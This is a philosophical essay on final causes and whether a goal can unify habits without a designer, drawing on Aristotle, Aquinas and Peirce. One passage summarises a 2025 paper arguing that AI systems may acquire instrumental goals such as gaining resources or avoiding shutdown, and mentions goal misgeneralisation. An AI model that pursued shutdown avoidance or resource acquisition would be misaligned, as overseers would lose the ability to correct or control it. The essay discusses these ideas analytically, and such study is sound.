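# Final Causes and the Unity of an Agent's Habits: Can a Goal Unify Behaviour Without a Designer?

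## What it would mean for a goal to unify habits

A final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens or exists. Explanation by final causes is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". People constantly explain one another's behaviour this way, as when they say that a man goes to bed early, eats plainly and runs every day because he is training for a race. The runner chose these habits with the race in mind, so the race can explain them. But many agents have habits that fit together even though nobody, including the agent, arranged them for an end. Animals are the obvious case, and much of human life seems to fit this description too. Philosophers disagree about whether an end can literally unify such habits or whether a shared end is just a convenient way of summarising them.

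### A woman who draws plants

A woman rises at five, walks the same hills every morning, draws plants, learns Latin and declines evening invitations. Even this bare list of habits helps explain what she does on a given day. In *Explaining Actions With Habits*, Pollard (2006) describes how people explain an act by citing a pattern of behaviour that the agent regularly repeats in characteristic circumstances and that has become automatic through repetition. For example, she is out on the hills this morning because she always is. But the list doesn't explain why she has these five habits rather than five others.

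Suppose instead that she is writing a book on the local plants. She decided on it some years ago and arranged her days around it. She goes out early because some of the flowers close by noon, she needs Latin to read the older catalogues, and she would lose the next morning if she stayed up late.

The same habits could have had a different history. In this version, she began walking because a doctor told her to, learned Latin because of a teacher she liked, had drawn since childhood, and had never enjoyed parties. Over several years the habits converged. She walked more slowly where there was more to look at, her drawings turned from views to flowers and then to the parts of flowers, and her Latin reading moved from Virgil to Linnaeus. One day a friend saw her shelf of notebooks and asked when the book would be finished, and she realised that she had been working on one.

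Her habits may have served the book in the years before she could have named it. If so, a goal that no one had in mind was at work. If not, the book is a label that she and her friend later gave to a collection of separate habits. Both answers are uncomfortable, and most theories of natural purpose in effect defend one or the other.

### Habits and dispositions

A habit, in the broad sense needed here, is a general readiness, acquired or inborn, to act in a certain way on a certain kind of occasion. Most definitions cover only what an agent acquires, but the reference entry *Habit* allows that instincts may count as natural habits, and the broad sense includes them. Readiness matters more than repetition. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American pragmatist John Dewey defined habit as "an acquired predisposition to ways or modes of response", and gave the example of a man whose habit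 of giving way to anger shows only once in his life, in a murderous attack. *The Significance of Habit* (2017) lists repetition among the marks of a typical habit, along with a social setting, endurance, a trigger in the environment and automatic performance. But it means the repetition that forms the habit, so it conflicts with Dewey less than it seems to.

A readiness of this kind is a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually identify a disposition by the conditions that trigger it and its characteristic behaviour. A vase is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and the woman still has her habit of walking when she spends a week in bed with flu. *Teleological Dispositions* starts from the intuition that a disposition is in some sense directed at its own manifestation. If that is right, each of her habits is already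 directed at something, but it doesn't follow that they are all directed at the same thing.

How many habits she has depends partly on how one counts. *The Significance of Habit* considers a man who always rinses before he brushes his teeth and always brushes after a meal. It treats the brushing as one habit, with the rinse as a part of it and the meal as its trigger. By the same reasoning, rising and walking might be a single morning routine. Calling her whole life one large habit, however, would settle the question of unity by relabelling, since her Latin is not a stage of her walk.

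Experimental psychologists often use "habit" more narrowly. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Samir Okasha (2022) describes criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. By these criteria, a rat's lever-pressing is "habitual" if the rat keeps pressing after experimenters have made the food unattractive to it, and goal-directed only if the pressing depends on whether the rat still wants the food. Goals do not govern habits in this narrow sense, whereas the broad sense leaves open whether a habit adjusts to its results.

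### Causes, functions, goals and design

In the *Physics*, Aristotle sorted the answers to "why?" into four kinds. The material cause of a statue is its bronze, and the formal cause is the shape or essence that makes it a statue. The efficient cause is the source of the change, here the sculptor's art. The final cause is what the change is for. Each of the four answers a "why?" question, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, it helps to think of a cause in this sense as a type of explanation and not only as something that pushes.

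Aristotle's own example of a final cause is a walk. When asked why a man is walking, we answer "to be healthy" and think we have given the cause. Aristotle also counts a person who gives advice as an efficient cause. So when the woman first went up the hills on her doctor's orders, the doctor was the efficient cause of the walk and health was its final cause, and these explanations are compatible. Aristotle notes that two things can even cause each other in these different senses, as hard work produces fitness and fitness is the purpose of hard work.

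A function is what a trait or part is for, whereas a goal belongs to a whole agent or its behaviour. Okasha points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Even a single piece of behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. For example, some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of the day. The philosopher Larry Wright took the goal of this movement to be constant light, because experimenters can steer the animals with lamps, and its function to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that what an animal steers by can differ from what makes the steering useful.

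An observer can assign a function to each trait without assuming that the traits serve a common purpose. Giving the whole organism a goal does assume this, and Okasha calls the required condition *unity of purpose*. People have it when their goals fit together, or at least do not plainly clash, and their actions tend to further those goals. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks it. Every evening the parasite makes the ant climb a blade of grass and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, and the fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. The climbing and the ant's foraging each have a good explanation, but no single goal of the ant's explains both.

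A designer is a mind that arranges a thing with the end already in view. Plato's *Timaeus* has a divine craftsman who models living things on eternal patterns, and William Paley argued in 1802 that the structure of living things showed the work of a benevolent Creator. Aristotle placed the end and the impetus toward it inside the organism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) explains. The woman who planned her book designed her own habits. The woman whose habits drew together had some purpose each morning, but she did not have the book in view, so habits can involve thought without having a designer.

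### Three kinds of unity

People who say that her habits belong together may mean that the habits have a common cause. Perhaps a childhood illness left her a light sleeper, restless and shy, and that is why she rises early, takes walks and refuses invitations. The habits would then share a cause without being *for* anything.

They may instead mean that the habits have a common explanation, which is a looser tie. The habits began separately, with the doctor, the teacher and the childhood pencils, but they may have lasted and come to fit together for a single reason. That reason might be the book, or it might be that the habits support one another, since a person who rises at five has little use for late evenings. Dewey thought character was this kind of thing, an "interpenetration of habits", and that without it there would be only an untied bundle of isolated acts. He argued that habits keep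 modifying one another because situations overlap, and he did not appeal to an end that the habits share.

In the most demanding sense, a goal unifies her habits if it sets a common standard by which some of what she does counts as a mistake. A drawing that smooths out the teeth of a leaf may be lovely but still be a bad illustration for a book on plants. A winter spent on Latin love poetry doesn't help the book either, even if there is nothing wrong with it as Latin. Biologists judge organs in a similar way. Philosophers commonly expect a theory of function to distinguish what a part is for from what it merely happens to be good for (noses hold up spectacles), and to allow for malfunction. Not everyone accepts the second requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Cummins's account implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot pump enough blood to sustain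 life lacks that function, rather than failing to perform it.

Standards are also easy to find if anyone may supply them. A passing runner who mistook the woman for another runner could fault her for stopping at every ditch. For a goal to unify her habits literally, it has to explain why they are together *and* supply a standard that is hers rather than the runner's. A common cause is not enough for this, and the history of how the habits came together suggests that one is not necessary either.

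### Three demands on an account without a designer

Critics have long made much the same complaints about teleology. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed several, including that it makes the future cause the present and that it attributes events to a mind where there is none. Later critics added that nobody can test it. We can turn each complaint into a requirement for any theory that explains behaviour by a goal without a designer.

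Explaining habits by their goal must not require the future to act on the past. Justin Garson gives the example of a kidney, which must already be in the body before it can filter blood, so its filtering seems to come too late to explain why it is there. Similarly, a book that does not yet exist cannot get anyone out of bed, but the woman who planned it gets up because of her earlier intention. Where there was no intention, something else in the past or present must explain the behaviour. The explanation must also work when the goal is never reached, since a salmon swims toward its home stream even if the stream has dried up, and the woman might die with the notebooks unsorted.

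The theory must not tacitly assume a planning mind either. She may have wanted to write the book all along without knowing it, but that claim needs evidence beyond the neatness of the result, because people see plans very readily. Okasha cites the hunting spider *Portia*, which seems to survey the ground and then takes a long detour to its prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider has no plan of the route and chooses where to turn at each moment by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

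Finally, we must be able to predict more from the goal than from the list of habits. Otherwise, saying that she does these things for the sake of the book adds nothing to saying that she does them. We can test this by imagining a change in her circumstances. Suppose a landowner fences off the hills. From the list alone, we can infer little more than that she will not be walking there. If the habits serve a book on the local plants, we can say a good deal about which of them will change and which will stay. Her walks should move to other ground in the district where the same plants grow, though she might also ask the landowner for a key. She may get up later if the new ground gets its light later. Her drawing and Latin should go on as before.

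Other goals fit the same five habits and lead to other expectations, and a second change of circumstances separates them further.

| What her habits serve | If a landowner fences off the hills | If a botanist lectures in the village one evening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the bare list) | No walks on the hills; the rest is open | She stays at home, as she always does |
| A book on the local plants | She walks where the same plants grow | She goes |
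| Her health | She walks any steep road, plants or no plants | She stays at home and sleeps |
| Solitude | She walks wherever there are no people | She stays at home |

The lecture is the more informative case because the book gives us reason to expect a break in a habit, whereas the list would only give us reason to expect the habit to continue.

A defender of the list can answer that it was too short, and that adding "walks in the meadows when the hills are closed" and "goes out in the evening for botanists" would let it predict everything that the goal did. This is true, but somebody has to know what to add, and the additions could be inferred from the goal before anyone had watched her in the new conditions. It is harder to say whether that shows the goal to be real or only a compact summary of many dispositions. The predictions are also less firm than a table makes them look. As Okasha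 notes, people sometimes change their goal or give up instead of finding another route to it, and the woman might take the fence as a reason to stop.

### The main answers

Aristotle held that living things have ends by nature, although nature does not deliberate. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, took a final cause to be a general kind of result, not a particular future event, and thought of a person's character as a purpose that is still developing. On Darwinian theories, a trait or habit is for the effect that led a process of selection to retain it. Theories of self-maintenance instead explain ends by how a living system's parts produce and preserve the conditions they depend on. In decision theory, a single utility function unifies an agent's choices. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the higher number, or the higher expected number when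 the outcome is uncertain. Some philosophers of action hold that agents unify themselves through the plans they commit to or the sense they make of what they have already done. One can also drop the further goal and hold that habits can form a practice in which acting well tends to make more good action possible.

These views differ on three questions. Does an end explain anything that ordinary efficient causes do not, so that the book helped explain the woman's habits before she could name it? Can we tell from behaviour which end it serves, or would another goal always fit the fences and the lectures equally well? And how unified are the habits of real agents, given that most people's are less orderly than hers?

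## Aristotle: ends in nature without a deliberating mind

In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle gives the classic defence of the view that a thing can have an end even though no mind arranged it. He begins with an objection.

### Rain, teeth and coincidence

Aristotle imagines an opponent who says that rain falls because rising vapour cools and turns to water. The rain makes corn grow, but it doesn't fall for that purpose, any more than it falls in order to rot corn on a threshing floor. The opponent asks why teeth should be any different. Perhaps some material process makes the front teeth sharp and the back teeth broad, and it is a coincidence that sharp teeth tear food and broad teeth grind it. Animals whose parts happened to suit them survived, and the others perished, like the "man-faced ox-progeny" of Empedocles, who lived about a century before Aristotle.

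Aristotle replies by appealing to regularity:

1. Teeth, like other natural things, come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Coincidences do not. Nobody puts frequent rain in winter down to coincidence, though we might if it rained often at the height of summer.
3. Teeth come about either by coincidence or for the sake of something.
4. So they come about for the sake of something, and since the opponent agrees that teeth are natural, some natural things have ends.

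The choice between coincidence and purpose seems too narrow, and Aristotle's own science contains counterexamples. He considered bile a useless residue that the body produces of necessity, as Gelber explains in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*. Lunar eclipses are very regular, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle denies that they have a final cause. Regularity alone therefore can't show that something has a purpose.

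Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, answers that the choice between coincidence and purpose covers only things that already look purposive, such as teeth. The opponent grants that they look purposive but attributes this to coincidence, so if coincidence fails, the appearance of purpose stands. This seems right as an account of the debate, but it makes the conclusion provisional. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise treats final causes here as the best explanation of why teeth regularly suit an animal's needs, not as something Aristotle has proved. A better explanation could replace this one, and Darwin later offered a much stronger rival than coincidence.

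The opponent can also resist the appeal to regularity. Teeth may be regular now only because the badly assembled animals have died out, in which case the regularity had a coincidental origin. Some commentators concede that Aristotle begs the question. John Cooper, for example, thinks the argument relies on Aristotle's belief that species have always existed, which the opponent rejects. Scharle tries to defend the argument by comparing animals with winter rain, which belongs to a cycle. Water falls when the sun withdraws and evaporates when the sun returns, so each winter's rain prepares the next. Animals likewise produce animals that go on to breed. Even Empedocles thought that animals come from seeds, so he should admit that they have the same sort of regularity as the weather, which he would never attribute to coincidence. This reading makes the argument fairer to the opponent, but it requires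 winter rain to have an end, and most scholars think that Aristotle's natural ends belong only to plants and animals.

Meyer (1992), in *Aristotle, Teleology, and Reduction*, explains Aristotle's idea of coincidence with a cook who aims at pleasure and happens to produce a healthy meal. With different ingredients, a skilled cook would still have made something delicious, but nothing in the art of cookery would have kept it healthy. Similarly, a man goes to the market to sell his olives and runs into someone who owes him money. If he had stopped on the way to talk to a friend, they would have missed each other. A coincidental result depends on nearly everything happening just as it did, while a result that is not a coincidence would have come about in a fair range of circumstances.

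We can apply this test to the woman who never planned her book on the local plants. In the early years, the fit between her habits and the book was accidental. She learned Latin because she liked the teacher, and would have learned German instead if she had liked the German teacher more. Later, she turned to drawing the parts of flowers and reading Linnaeus. If she would have done so even with different hills around her and different books available, the fit was no longer accidental. Aristotle would still ask what in her produced it.

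### Spiders, swallows and shipbuilders

Aristotle argues that an end does not need somebody to have it in mind. He points out that swallows make nests and spiders make webs without art, inquiry or deliberation. He then extends the argument to plants, whose leaves grow to shade the fruit and whose roots go down because their nourishment is there. He thinks it absurd to deny a purpose merely because we do not see the agent deliberating.

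Even human skill works this way, Aristotle says, because "art does not deliberate." A practised scribe, for example, doesn't ponder how to form each letter. If the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would become a ship by nature. His closest comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself.

Aristotle locates the efficient cause of a statue in the art of bronze-casting more than in the artist. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this art as what it takes to turn a lump of bronze into a statue, which includes making a model, preparing a mould, and melting and pouring the metal. Each step is for the sake of the statue, and we can say so without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires. So when Aristotle explains nature by analogy with craft, he need not be assuming that a mind is at work in it.

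A critic can still reply that shipbuilding got its purpose from people. The shipbuilder who no longer deliberates learned from others who did, and somebody wanted a ship. If so, his unthinking skill doesn't show that an end can exist with no mind anywhere in its history. The spider is better evidence because it had no teacher.

Natural ends also provide a standard of failure. Aristotle thinks deformed offspring are nature's mistakes in the same sense that a grammarian's slip in writing or a doctor's wrong dose is a mistake. The standard comes from the kind of animal the offspring is, not from what an observer wants of it.

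Aristotle's biology shows how one end can unify a whole way of living. Gelber gives the example of birds with hooked talons, which hunt from a great height and so need sharp sight. Aristotle believed that sharp sight requires moist eyes, which are easy to injure, so these birds need eyelids. The bird's hunting habits and the build of its face belong together because both serve its life. However, Gelber notes that Aristotle takes the way of life itself as given. He asks how an elephant's trunk helps it breathe while it feeds in water, but never why an animal that lives like that exists.

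### What kind of cause an end is

Aristotle thinks that natural things have ends, though no divine craftsman assigned them and the future does not act on the past. It is harder to say what he thinks having an end consists in. Gotthelf (1987), in *Aristotle's Conception of Final Causality*, proposed an influential answer. An acorn has a potential to become an oak, and in growing it realises that potential. If we could replace this description with a longer one that mentions only what earth, air, fire and water tend to do, the oak would just be what the elements happened to produce. On Gotthelf's reading we can't, because at least one of the potentials at work is irreducibly a potential for an organism of that form, and this is what it means for the acorn to grow for the sake of the oak.

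Some critics complain that Gotthelf has turned the final cause into a feature of the efficient cause, since an acorn with the power to produce an oak is simply an efficient cause of oaks. David Charles thinks that an end must explain by being *good*. That is easy to understand in human action, where someone can see that a goal is good and act on it. Gelber doubts that appealing to goodness helps where there is no rational agent, and thinks the complaint against Gotthelf may be weaker than it looks. For Aristotle, an efficient cause is a source of some specific kind of change, not just a collision, so we should expect it to be closely connected with an end.

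Gotthelf's reading makes natural ends depend on a claim about chemistry that few biologists today would accept. Meyer's reading avoids this problem. On this view, the elements could completely determine how teeth grow, and the teeth could still grow for the sake of chewing, as long as their growth was not an accident. Meyer tentatively suggests that inheritance could make this possible. Parents pass on their kind of teeth to their young. The teeth were good for the parents, who would not have lived to breed without them, so the young have such teeth because such teeth are good. This would explain why a kind of animal persists, but not how it began.

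Other scholars have suggested that the four causes are only four ways of answering "why?". A final cause would then exert no force, and it would not be mysterious. According to Gelber, this interpretation has become less widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Nathanael Stein, holds that causes are primarily ways in which some parts of nature explain others, and only derivatively ways in which we explain things. If an end were merely a convenient answer, the woman's friend could explain her walks by her book and her neighbour could explain them by fresh air, and there would be no fact for them to disagree about.

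### How habits become a character

Aristotle thinks that swallows build their nests by nature, but that people become honest or brave by habit, which completes a capacity for virtue that nature gives them. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he remarks that you couldn't train a stone to rise even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, whereas people do respond to training. We become just by doing just things, in the same way that we become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre.

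This sounds circular, since only a just person, it seems, could do just things. Aristotle replies that a learner and a just person can perform the same act in different ways. A boy may return what he borrowed because his father told him to. A just man knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. What people enjoy also indicates their character, so someone who refuses a third helping but resents doing so is not yet temperate. This kind of habituation changes what people want as well as what they do, so the result is very unlike the rat's lever-pressing, which continues after the food has lost its appeal.

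Human character has designers, at least in part. Parents and teachers train children with an end in view, and Aristotle says that lawgivers try to make citizens good by forming their habits. Character is therefore a less clear case of unity without a designer than a spider's web.

Habits that people acquire one at a time might still conflict. Aristotle's solution, in Book VI, is practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live as a whole. Children and animals can be naturally bold or gentle, but without judgement such traits do harm, just as a powerful man who cannot see falls heavily. A person may have one natural trait and lack another, but full virtue requires practical wisdom, and Aristotle says that whoever has practical wisdom has all the virtues. One plausible way to fill in the argument is that a brave person must know what is worth a risk, and someone with a distorted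 view of money or of what she owes to others will misjudge this.

The obvious objection is that some brave people are unfair. Aristotle has to say that their bravery is only the natural kind. This is consistent, but it means very few people have any virtue, so the doctrine describes an ideal character more than it describes how most people's habits fit together.

### One highest end?

Aristotle begins the *Ethics* by remarking that every art, inquiry, action and choice seems to aim at some good. These aims form chains. Bridle-makers serve riders, riders serve the general, and the general aims at victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never stop and our desire would be "empty and vain". He concludes that if there is an end we want for itself, and we want everything else for its sake, it must be the highest good. Knowing it, he says, would help us as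 a target helps archers.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Peter Geach after her accused Aristotle of a slip in logic. Even if every chain of purposes stops somewhere, they need not all stop at the same place. Every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. If we write *E(a, e)* for "action *a* ultimately aims at end *e*", the mistake is to infer the second of these lines from the first:

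- ∀*a* ∃*e* *E(a, e)*: every action has some ultimate end.
- ∃*e* ∀*a* *E(a, e)*: some one end is the ultimate end of every action.

Defenders point out that Aristotle's sentence about the highest good begins with "if". A few chapters later he also allows that there may be several ends of action, in which case the good we can achieve will be all of them, so he evidently saw the gap. This probably clears him of the fallacy, but it also means the opening chapters don't establish a single end. He then identifies the highest end as happiness, or living well, and the dispute becomes about what sort of unity happiness has.

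W. F. R. Hardie, in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* (1965), distinguished a *dominant* end, which is one activity that a person values above all others, from an *inclusive* end, which is a life in which several independently valuable things have their place. Hardie thought that Aristotle had glimpsed the inclusive idea but mostly argued for a dominant end, which Book X identifies as philosophical contemplation. J. L. Ackrill, in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974), argued that Book I describes an inclusive end. We can do one thing for the sake of another because it is part of it, as a golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, where putting is part of the game and not a preliminary to it. In the same way, we can value friendship and knowledge both for themselves and for the sake of a happy life, because they are parts of one.

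Suppose the woman who draws plants also looks after a sick brother. If the book is her dominant end, she has a clear standard for everything she does, but caring for her brother must either help the book or take second place to it. That is a strange way to describe most people's devotion. Ackrill's view fits her better, but it risks making unity trivial, since we can turn any collection of aims into a single end by joining them with "and". If her end is just "the book and my brother", she still has no way to decide what to do when he falls ill in the week the orchids flower. An inclusive end unifies her habits only if it settles how much room each part should have. The rules of golf settle this for putting, but it is less clear what settles it for a life. Alasdair MacIntyre later looked for part of the answer in shared practices.

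### Aquinas and the archer

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, accepted Aristotle's natural ends and argued from them that God exists. In the Fifth Way, the last of the five proofs in his *Summa Theologiae*, he observes that natural bodies without awareness always or nearly always act in the same way, so as to bring about what is best, and he argues that this can't be by chance. He then adds a premise that Aristotle did not use: a thing without awareness can tend towards an end only if an intelligent being directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concludes that an intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and that this being is God.

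Every account of purpose without a designer must deny the premise about the archer. The premise has some appeal. An end that doesn't exist yet has to make a difference now, and the most familiar way for this to happen is for somebody to have it in mind. But an arrow is a poor model for a swallow, since it does nothing to correct its course when the wind blows it aside. Aquinas saw part of the difficulty. He says elsewhere in the *Summa* that the arrow receives from the archer a motion foreign to it, whereas creatures receive from God their own nature. In his commentary on the *Physics* he even takes over the image of timber that could turn itself into a ship, and describes nature as a divine art within things. (The conclusion also has a gap like the one Anscombe found in the *Ethics*. If some mind directs each thing, it doesn't follow that one mind directs them all.)

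Aquinas and Aristotle therefore agree that a natural thing's end works from within it, but disagree about whether a mind had to put it there. Johnson (2005), in *Aristotle on Teleology*, describes Aristotle as rejecting his predecessors' appeals to mind or god as the primary causes of natural things. In Aristotle's account, the parent, rather than a mind, exists beforehand and fixes the end. An acorn grows into an oak because it came from one. This answers Aquinas only if there was always an earlier oak, or if something other than a mind can explain the first oak.

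### Natural ends and the goals of artefacts

Living things also differ from artefacts in having parents. For Aristotle, a natural thing has within itself a source of its own movement and rest, and a bed, considered as a bed, does not. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed, whereas a human being comes from a human being. The bed gets its end from the carpenter who makes it and the person who sleeps in it, while the wood keeps whatever tendencies it had.

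Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies this distinction to AI systems and classes them as artefacts. On this account, their ends come from the people who design, train and deploy them, and may conflict because different people impose them at different levels. Fourie wants to explain *instrumental goals*, which are aims such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with many other aims. He uses Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, or what must be so if a given end is to come about. For example, a saw must be made of iron if it is to cut. Similarly, if people train a system to plan far ahead and use it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources, although nobody told it to. Other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when separate causes happen to meet, as the two men did in the market. Fourie concludes that developers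 should manage such goals by, for instance, having systems plan less far ahead, rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs.

The comparison with the saw may overstate the case. Gelber explains that Aristotle distinguishes what an end requires from what merely serves it better, and extra resources are often useful but not required. The word "imposed" is also a problem, because a carpenter has the bed in mind before making it, whereas training can produce a system that competently pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Fourie discusses this problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, but it does not fit his classification well. Such a goal comes from training, so it is not natural in Aristotle's sense, but nobody intended it, so it is not much like the purpose of a bed either.

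## Peirce: the final cause as a kind of result, and character as a developing purpose

Aristotle's idea that the parent determines its offspring's end fits acorns better than people, who sometimes form aims that nobody had before. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) kept Aristotle's division between efficient and final causes, but he gave chance a role in final causation and thought that a person's ends develop as the person does.

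### A kind of result, reached in no particular way

Peirce gave his main definition of final causation in 1902, in *Natural Classes*, which discusses how to sort things into real kinds rather than merely convenient ones. He defined it as the way of bringing facts about in which "a general description of result is made to come about", without any compulsion for it to happen in one particular way. A conscious purpose is only the most familiar form of final cause.

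His discussion of lamps shows what he meant by "general". A man who wants an economical lamp burns whichever oil gives him enough light most cheaply, and a man who lives nearer a different supply burns a different oil. A brighter lamp would be better for Peirce's eyes, but it would cost too much and be worse for his lungs, so he compromises. A desire is therefore for a kind of thing and leaves open which instance will satisfy it, and an instance that falls a little short of the ideal is far better than nothing.

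Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, uses another of Peirce's examples to explain why a final cause can't be a future event. Someone who wants an apple pie wants a certain kind of pie rather than a particular one. Although her desire occurs at a particular time, its object is a kind, which has no date. So Peirce's theory does not require the future to act on the past. It also allows for failure, because the salmon's end is the same kind of result even if its home stream has dried up.

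Peirce also offered a way to recognise a tendency towards an end. If something blocks one chain of mechanical causes, an independent chain will, within limits, bring about the result or come close to it. The fence across the hills was meant to test this. Aristotle had looked for things that always or usually come about in the same way. Short (2007), in *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, points out that Peirce instead looked for results that stay the same while the steps vary. Hulswit compares the difference to that between a bus and a tram, which both have a terminus, although only the bus can take another street to reach it.

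### The bullet and the sheriff

A kind of result can't push anything, so efficient causes have to bring it about. Later in *Natural Classes*, Peirce imagines shooting at an eagle in flight. He aims a little ahead of the bird because his purpose is to hit it. Once the bullet has left the rifle, however, "stupid efficient causation" takes over, and the bullet does not swerve if the eagle swoops aside.

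Peirce compares final and efficient causes to a court and its sheriff. Without a sheriff, a court's rulings would have no effect. The sheriff could still use his fists without the court, but Peirce thinks that an efficient cause without any law would not even be a cause. One thing might happen after another, but not *because of* it, since "because" implies some regularity.

Short argues that the sheriff in Peirce's comparison stands only for the fact that a law takes effect on a particular occasion, not for somebody who applies it. If a law needed an agent to enforce it, the comparison would seem to bring back a mind, because a sheriff understands his orders. It would also start a regress, because we would have to explain how the law influenced that agent, and a second agent would need the same explanation.

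According to Hulswit, efficient causation taken by itself relates two events, while final causation relates three things:

- *A*, the efficient cause: the hunter fires ahead of the eagle.
- *B*, the effect: the bullet crosses the eagle's path.
- *K*, the kind of result: a hit.

*A* produces *B*, and *K* explains why the hunter did something that would have an effect like *B*. If the bird dies, its death is a further event and plays no part in causing the shot. The woman's case has the same structure. She turns up a wet lane (*A*) and arrives among the orchids (*B*), and the kind of result that explains the turn might be an accurate record of the district's plants (*K*).

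### How habits form and spread

Peirce had written about character ten years earlier, in *The Law of Mind* (1892). He argued there that the mind's only law is that ideas tend to spread and affect other ideas. As they spread they lose intensity, but they become more general and join together. His example was the red of a cardinal's robes, which he had not seen for many years. The memory had become feeble, and it called up so many other reds that he could no longer pick out the original.

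A habit, in this essay, is a general idea that has gained the power to call out reactions. Peirce compares the workings of habit to three forms of inference. In induction, a person draws a general rule from cases. Similarly, when several sensations have something in common and the same reaction follows each one, the common idea eventually calls out the reaction by itself. In deduction, a person applies a rule to a case, which corresponds to a habit in operation. Peirce's example is a frog's severed hind legs, which kick when someone pinches them.

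The third form, which he called hypothesis, is the most relevant to unity. Here several different reactions come together under one idea. Most people find it hard to move their hands round two parallel circles in opposite directions. A learner has to attend to each part of the movement separately, until "suddenly a general conception of the action springs up" and the whole thing becomes easy. The idea that unites the movements is a product of practising them. (The example is not a perfect model for the woman's habits, since the learner was trying to make that movement from the start.)

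Peirce insisted that mental habits make a reaction more likely but never inevitable. If they were rigid, they would become "wooden and ineradicable", and nobody could form new ones. *Peirce's inquiry on habits* (Bernardi della Rosa, 2021) starts from a later manuscript in which Peirce defines habit more formally. He says that a thing has a habit if it *would* tend to behave in a certain way in circumstances of a certain kind. This is close to the broad sense of habit as a general readiness.

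Peirce applied the idea far beyond minds. Fernández and Campbell (2019), in *From tendencies to purposes*, quote an 1890 passage in which he says that all things, even atoms, have a tendency to take habits, and that this tendency strengthens itself as it operates. They see him as a forerunner of philosophers who now explain causation by the dispositions of things. One can accept his account of human habits without accepting his claim about atoms.

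### A person as a coordination of ideas

The spread of activity through an organism is not enough to make it a person. Peirce describes a slime mould irritated at one point. Activity gradually spreads from there, and irritating a second point sets off another, independent disturbance. He believed that the mould had feelings but "plainly no personality".

It lacks coordination. Recent observations of double and multiple personality had persuaded Peirce that a personality is "some kind of coordination or connection of ideas", since one body could apparently have more than one. He also held that a connection between ideas is itself a general idea. A personality is therefore something general, which takes time to live out and is not complete at any moment.

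Peirce then says that the coordination in a person involves purpose, and that this is more than the pursuit of an end fixed beforehand. It is "a developmental teleology". A person's general idea is conscious now, but it already influences future acts in ways of which the person is not yet conscious. His argument that this is essential to being a person is very short, and we can set it out as follows:

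1. A personality refers to the future, in that present ideas are already shaping acts that the person does not foresee.
2. If all of a person's ends were already explicit, the rest of life could only carry them out.
3. Merely carrying out predetermined purposes is mechanical and leaves no room for growth.
4. So a being whose ends were all explicit would have no personality.

The third step is doubtful. The hunter has a definite purpose, but Peirce used him to illustrate final causation as opposed to mechanical causation. According to Hulswit, Peirce held that in mechanical behaviour the starting point completely determines the end state, there is only one way to get there, and the process could run backwards. None of this is true of a hunter who follows an eagle over the hills for a week, learning its ways. So "mechanical" must mean something looser here, namely that nothing that happens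 along the way changes the end.

In that looser sense the third step is true, but then the argument assumes that someone's ends have to change for them to be a person. A nun who took a vow at twenty and kept it for sixty years seems to have a great deal of character. Peirce could reply that she spent those years discovering what the vow required. This reply is good, and his later claim that every desire is general supports it, but it also means that no human being's ends are completely explicit. Even the woman who planned her book from the beginning had not decided whether to include mosses, or whether to arrange the plants by season or by family. Peirce's argument therefore counts only against an agent whose ends leave nothing to work out, such as one with a fixed utility function that ranks every outcome. It doesn't show that people who plan their lives lack personality.

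### The book before she could name it

The woman who never planned a book may have had a general idea early on, something like *looking closely at what grows here*. She had it in mind whenever she stopped at a ditch, and it was already influencing things she didn't foresee, such as her choice of Linnaeus over Virgil. When her friend asked about the book, her end became more definite.

If this is right, her end during those years was less definite than a book, and writing the book was one way of making it definite. A collection of pressed flowers might have been another. The book was therefore neither her hidden goal in those years nor just a label she attached to them later. This seems to me the most natural description of how many people come to have a life's work, and neither of the two uncomfortable answers in the original puzzle allowed for it.

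This is true of her, though, only if the idea made a difference. The idea doesn't explain why she began to walk or to learn Latin, since the doctor and the teacher explain that. At most it explains why these habits lasted and why they changed in the same direction. Suppose instead that she slowed down because of a bad knee, and read Linnaeus because the village library had no more Virgil. Her habits would fit the book just as well, but no developing purpose would have united them.

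### Does a gas have a final cause?

Peirce's 1902 definition seems to cover too much. A gas released into a room spreads evenly, and this general result is the same each time, even though the molecules can take any of an immense number of paths.

The gas spreads through the room because there are vastly more ways for its molecules to be spread out than bunched up. No force drives them towards the emptier parts. Suppose there are 100 molecules in a box, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right. The chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰, but the chance that each half contains between 40 and 60 is about 96 per cent. A cubic centimetre of gas at atmospheric pressure and freezing point contains about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, so a noticeably uneven spread practically never happens.

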